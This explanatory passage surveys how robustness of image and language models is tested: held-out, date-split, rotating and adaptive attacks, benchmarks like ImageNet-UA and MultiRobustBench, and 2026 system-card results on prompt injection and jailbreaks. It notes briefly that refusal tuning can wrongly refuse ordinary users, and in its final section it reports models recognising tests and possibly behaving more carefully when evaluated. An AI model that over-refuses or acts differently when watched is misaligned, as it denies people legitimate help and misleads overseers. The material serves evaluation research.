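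In the theory of abstention, refusing an unfamiliar input carries no penalty unless the input comes from the ordinary distribution. Someone who writes in a rare language or asks about a recent event may look as unfamiliar as an attacker, and the rejection guarantee does little to protect them from being refused. Refusal tuning trains a model to decline certain questions but doesn't guarantee a limit on its errors on the others.

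## Testing with held-out, rotating and adaptive attacks

A developer who cannot prove that a model resists new attacks has to test it, and the test's design determines which claims the result can support. Suppose a developer wants to train a language model against four types of misleading cue and find out whether the protection extends beyond them. Five test designs are common.

| Test design | Claim that a good result supports |
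|---|---|
| Fixed test set, the same for every model | The model resists these prompts and others much like them |
| Leaving out one type at a time: train on three types, test on the fourth, and repeat for each type | The training method protects against a new type, if it differs from the trained types about as much as these four differ from each other |
| Split by date: train on attacks published before a certain day, test on later ones | The method would have protected against the next attacks that researchers published |
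| Rotating test set, with new prompts at regular intervals | The model resists the failures that people are currently able to find |
| Adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and responds to it | This attacker could not defeat the model with the time and information available |

### How the designs go wrong

A fixed test set becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers keep the model versions that score well on it and its prompts may end up in training data. Attacks can become less reliable as tests too. *RobustBench* (2020) warns that researchers had tried so many new attacks on the same few public models that some attacks may have become specialized to them. Such an attack looks strong in publications but may miss the weaknesses of a different defense.

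When researchers leave out one type at a time, the result depends on how they divide the types. If "I believe the answer is B" and "My teacher thinks it's B" count as two types, leaving one out tests little more than a new wording. Leaving out a whole group of related types is stricter, although people can misjudge which types are related, as they did with the two kinds of image noise. With four types, leaving out one at a time also means testing four models, each trained on three types. The developer will probably release a fifth model trained on all four, with no held-out type left to test it on.

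Splitting attacks by date prevents the developer from holding out a conveniently easy type. It also resembles real use, where a defense has to handle attacks that appear after it was built. But if most new attacks are variations on old ones, as Dabas and colleagues argue from two years of attack papers, a good result may only mean that attacks changed little between the two periods. Language models pose a further problem because their training data includes much of the internet. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of a 2026 model, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026. An attack published that spring could be in the training data even if nobody used it in safety training.

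Scores from different rounds of a rotating test set are hard to compare. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the model may have become worse or the new prompts may be harder. The developer can tell these explanations apart by running the previous model on the new prompts and the new model on the old ones.

Any of these designs can also leave out the inputs that matter. Gupta and colleagues point out that tests with only wrong cues, placed where they were in training, would have missed both that correct cues had lost influence and that moving the cue had an effect. The way researchers read the model's answer can also change the result. When Gupta and colleagues took the answer from the first word-piece the model would produce, it differed from the model's written answer on up to a fifth of prompts.

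### When a held-out type is no longer held out

A held-out attack type can shape a model without ever appearing in its training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions with different settings, tests each on five held-out types, and releases the version that does best. Assume that none of the versions is any good, so that each has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. A given version passes all five tests with probability 1/32. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

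$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{20} \approx 47\%$$

The developer would have almost an even chance of finding a version with a perfect record, and that version would still fail against half of all further types of attack.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines a defender's *knowledge set* as every attack that the defender uses information about when choosing a model. An attack that helped to set the learning rate is therefore a known attack, just like one in the training data. To keep an attack type held out, the developer needs three separate groups of types: one for training, one for choosing settings, and one for a single final test. When only eight or ten types exist, this split leaves few for each group.

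The measure developers use to choose settings can also favor the wrong kind of model. Gupta and colleagues chose learning rates using a score that combines resistance to wrong cues with accuracy without a cue. Following a correct cue never improves this score, so it gives developers no reason to prefer a model that can tell correct cues from wrong ones.

The same researchers handled another form of the problem well. They first noticed in Gemma's results that the protection depends on the cue's position. Those results could not also confirm the pattern, so the researchers treated Llama as the fresh test.

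If a test shows that the model still falls for planted earlier answers, the developer has good reason to add examples of them to the next round of training. This benefits users, but the test then measures only resistance to new examples of a trained type. After a few such rounds, every type that began as held out is in the training data, and rising scores on the old tests are not evidence of transfer. Each round of testing therefore needs attack types that played no part in earlier rounds.

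### ImageNet-UA

Researchers have built shared image benchmarks for this kind of test. The best known grew out of the 32 attacks of five types that Kang and colleagues tried on ImageNet. A follow-up paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), introduced the benchmark, ImageNet-UA. It treats ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise as already known to the developer and tests the model on six other attacks: ℓ1 noise, elastic deformation, JPEG changes, fog, snow, and Gabor noise, which lays a texture of short stripes over the picture.

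A search adjusts the fog, snow and stripes to mislead the particular model. Random versions barely affected the classifiers, but after the search, faint snow was more effective than heavy random snowfall.

The benchmark's score for one attack is its *Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness* (UAR), which covers six sizes of the attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

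Acc is the tested model's accuracy under attack A at size ε_k. ATA is the best accuracy that a standard network reached at that size after training against A. If the model's accuracies at the six sizes add up to 240 and the ATA values add up to 400, the UAR is 60. Dividing by ATA keeps a very strong attack from making every defense look bad.

The table gives some of the results on 100 classes of ImageNet. The last column is the average UAR over the six held-out attacks.

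| Training (largest change allowed) | Accuracy without attack (%) | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ2 | Average of held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ (4) | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ (16) | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ (32) | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 (2,400) | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ (16) and ℓ2 (4,800) | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training with ℓ∞ noise was the most popular defense at the time, and researchers usually judged it by its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. Raising the size of the training attack from 4 to 16 improved that accuracy by 17 points but lowered average accuracy under held-out attacks by 5.

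The same rows show how the choice of settings can make a method look better than it is. ℓ∞ training has its best held-out average, 42.3, at size 4, but a developer would have to see the held-out scores to know to choose that size. Choosing by the ℓ∞ score leads to size 16 and a held-out average of 37.5, which is the fairer figure. The ℓ2 result doesn't have this problem because, of the six sizes that Kang and colleagues tried, 2,400 scored best on both the ℓ2 attack and the held-out ones.

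Training with ℓ2 noise substantially raised the UAR for every held-out attack except fog, including attacks that look nothing like ℓ2 noise. But models trained against a particular attack still did much better on it, scoring above 80 and often above 90. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice as much computation as ℓ2 alone and raised the average by only 0.2, probably because the two kinds of noise are so similar.

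Some methods without adversarial training also helped. AugMix, which mixes simple random transformations of each image, raised an ordinary network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. Training another network on about a billion extra images raised its average from 13.4 to 19.0.

Kang and colleagues ask researchers who report results on ImageNet-UA not to train on its six attacks. Nothing enforces this rule, and a researcher who follows it can still compare many methods on the benchmark and publish the one that scores best. The benchmark also summarizes each defense only by its average score.

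### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* adds a worst-case score. It tests 16 published defenses for CIFAR-10 against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. The types are the three kinds of ℓp noise, color changes, small shifts of pixels, elastic deformation, two kinds of JPEG change, and changes limited by the perceptual distance LPIPS. For each attack, the benchmark divides a defense's accuracy by the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack. A defense's average score is the mean of these ratios, and its worst-case score is the lowest, both out of 100.

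The best average score was 67.8, from a model trained on three norms with extra images. The best worst-case score was 3.3. Since the specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the model with that score labels at most 3.3% of pictures correctly under its worst attack. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so none of the 16 defenses did better than guessing against its worst attack.

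The defenses also rank differently on the two scores. The three best models by worst-case score came fourth to sixth by average score. Those three models label only about 72% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89% for the model with the best average.

In a separate experiment with perceptual adversarial training, Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. The decline came from elastic deformation, and the worst-case score rose on every other attack type. If the benchmark had left out elastic attacks, longer training would have appeared to improve both scores. Smaller networks also tended to score better than larger ones, the reverse of the usual finding when the test uses only the trained attack.

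The worst-case score includes each attack at its greatest strength, so a single very strong attack can determine it. A developer should also look at the strength at which accuracy collapses. Other scores may be too high because the benchmark, to save time, uses only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for ℓp noise, which makes it less likely to expose gradient masking. It also accepts only models that always give the same output for the same image, so it cannot rank defenses like diffusion purification.

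### What a handful of held-out types can show

Even a perfect record on held-out attacks is weak evidence when there are only a few of them. None of the papers above makes the following calculation, which is original and deliberately generous to the defense. Assume that someone draws m attack types independently from all the types the model might face, and that the defense passes on every one, where passing means, say, keeping accuracy above 50%. If the defense would fail on a share q of all types, the chance of this perfect record is

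$$(1-q)^m$$

The largest q that still gives the perfect record a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

| Held-out types, all passed | 95% upper bound on the share of further types that defeat the defense (original calculation) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Experiments on misleading cues typically use five types. A defense that passed all five could still fail on almost half of all other types. A defense that failed on one of ten types could still fail on up to 39% of the others.

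Real tests are weaker than this because researchers don't draw attack types at random. They use the ones they know about and can easily program, and many of these are similar to each other. If ten types amount to only three independent ones, the bound is 63% instead of 26%. The choice of settings weakens the tests further, as in the example of the 20 versions.

The bound is almost irrelevant against an adaptive attacker, because it describes how often a randomly drawn type succeeds and the attacker does not draw at random. Suppose a defense has passed 59 types and fails on only 5% of the rest. An attacker who tries 60 more types, even blindly, has a 95% chance of finding one that works and can then use it every time. An attacker who understands the defense may need only a few attempts.

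### People who write new failures for each new model

If a fixed collection of attacks stops being a useful test, people can keep writing new ones. Kang and colleagues note that something similar already happens with online ads. Advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads, and the blockers' developers then have to respond.

In *dynamic adversarial data collection*, researchers organize this contest themselves. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did so in *Adversarial NLI*. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure has four steps:

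1. A person reads a passage and writes a sentence that the current model labels wrongly.
2. Other people check that the writer's label is right.
3. The researchers set some of these examples aside as a test and add the rest to the training data.
4. They train a new model, and the writers try to fool that one.

RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was trained on all the data after three rounds. It scored 73.8% on the first round's test, 48.9% on the second and 44.4% on the third. Guessing would score about 33%. Training on earlier failures had clearly not prevented new ones. But the falling scores are a poor measure of progress, because each round's writers faced a stronger model and the third round used passages from a wider range of sources. A test made of one model's failures is also unfair to that model, which scores badly on it by design.

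Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public platform, Dynabench. It started with four tasks: language inference, question answering, classifying text as positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. The platform allows a test to be replaced repeatedly, but people still have to write and check the examples.

Training on questions written to fool a model may not make a model more robust in general. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) compared training on such questions with training on ordinary ones. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other questions of that kind, but worse on a varied collection of ordinary questions from new sources. The question writers had apparently concentrated on a narrow set of tricks.

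In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022), Wallace, Williams and colleagues asked whether this changes over a longer period. They collected 20 rounds of language-inference examples about a small set of passages. In one condition, writers tried to fool the latest model, and in another they wrote examples without trying to fool one. On a test prepared by experts, models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on the other examples. The adversarial examples were also more varied in vocabulary and grammar, and contained fewer accidental hints about the right label.

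The 20 rounds produced a more robust model than the same process without an opponent, plausibly because the examples were varied. Spending those rounds on a few passages let the writers explore them thoroughly, which would be much harder for everything a chatbot might discuss. The experiment also covered only one task, and the training included the new tricks the writers invented. It therefore shows better coverage of the possible failures in that task, but doesn't test whether the model would resist a kind of attack that none of the writers had thought of.

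### Letting the attacker respond

An adaptive test comes closest to what a determined adversary would do. A single successful attack proves that the defense has a weakness, but a failed attack may mean either that the defense is strong or that the attacker was weak. For example, DiffPure looked strong until Lee and Kim improved the search, and a trained attacker did worse against one small language model than fixed templates had.

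Testers can reduce this uncertainty by running several unrelated kinds of attack, including simple fixed ones and methods that work with and without gradients. They should also report how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. If an attacker is still finding new failures when the budget runs out, the final score depends on the size of the budget as much as on the model. If the success rate stops growing early, more of the same search would add little, though a different kind of search might find more failures.

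Testing only with fixed prompts can badly understate the remaining risk. In tests of two of Anthropic's 2026 models, the Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found that almost all confirmed failures came from attackers that adjusted their approach after a refusal.

An adaptive attacker can also lose its value as a test. If a developer trains the model on everything the attacker finds, the model learns to resist that attacker, and testing with it again shows little about how the model would handle other attackers. The final test therefore needs an attacker that the developer did not train against, ideally one run by other people who know how the defense works.

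### Repeating the question

Most of these tests use each prompt only once, but an attacker can try again. If a model answers a prompt wrongly 3% of the time, independently on each try, someone who sends it 100 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, measured this kind of unreliability on easy questions without any adversary. It used 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when models got credit only for being right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

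Some of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time, so the lower figure doesn't show that the variants are harder than the original questions. A developer who reports only single tries would miss how much a small error rate matters to anyone who needs every answer to be right. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 8 to 80 points.

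The exam also uses some methods for keeping a test fresh. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI failed at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how often models fail on easy questions in general. About 80% of the prompts remain private, which makes them less likely to end up in training data. Google DeepMind also opened a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that the best models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

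### What system cards reported in 2026

Developers publish a *system card* with each major model to describe how they tested it. The tests in Anthropic's 2026 cards combine several of the designs above and focus particularly on *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page. One card from June has a section on adaptive attackers that includes a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. A bug bounty is both rotating and adaptive because participants choose their own methods and can respond to each change in the defense.

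The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers outside testers' attempts at prompt injection and reports results separately for coding, computer use and web browsing. This is useful because a defense that works in one setting may fail in another. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations. External evaluators tested different versions of the model, including some without training to refuse harmful requests, and their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

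A model can outperform earlier models on one benchmark and still fail often against another type of attack. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, an earlier model, had the best result up to that time on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports mixed results. The model did as well as or better than its predecessor on every prompt-injection test in the card, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. In long conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than before, but requests about surveillance and influence operations worse.

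The same card reports no evidence of a critical-severity *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards serious enough to fall in the top category. How reassuring this is depends on who searched, for how long and with what knowledge of the safeguards. To judge any of these scores as evidence of transfer, a reader would also need to know which attack types the developer trained on and whether it used the test to choose between versions of the model.

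Recent models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which creates another difficulty. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures published by Anthropic. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The audit looked for misconduct and did not measure resistance to misleading inputs, so the percentages may not apply to tests of that resistance. But if a model is more careful when a prompt looks like a test, even a well-designed set of held-out attacks will overstate how well it resists them in ordinary use.
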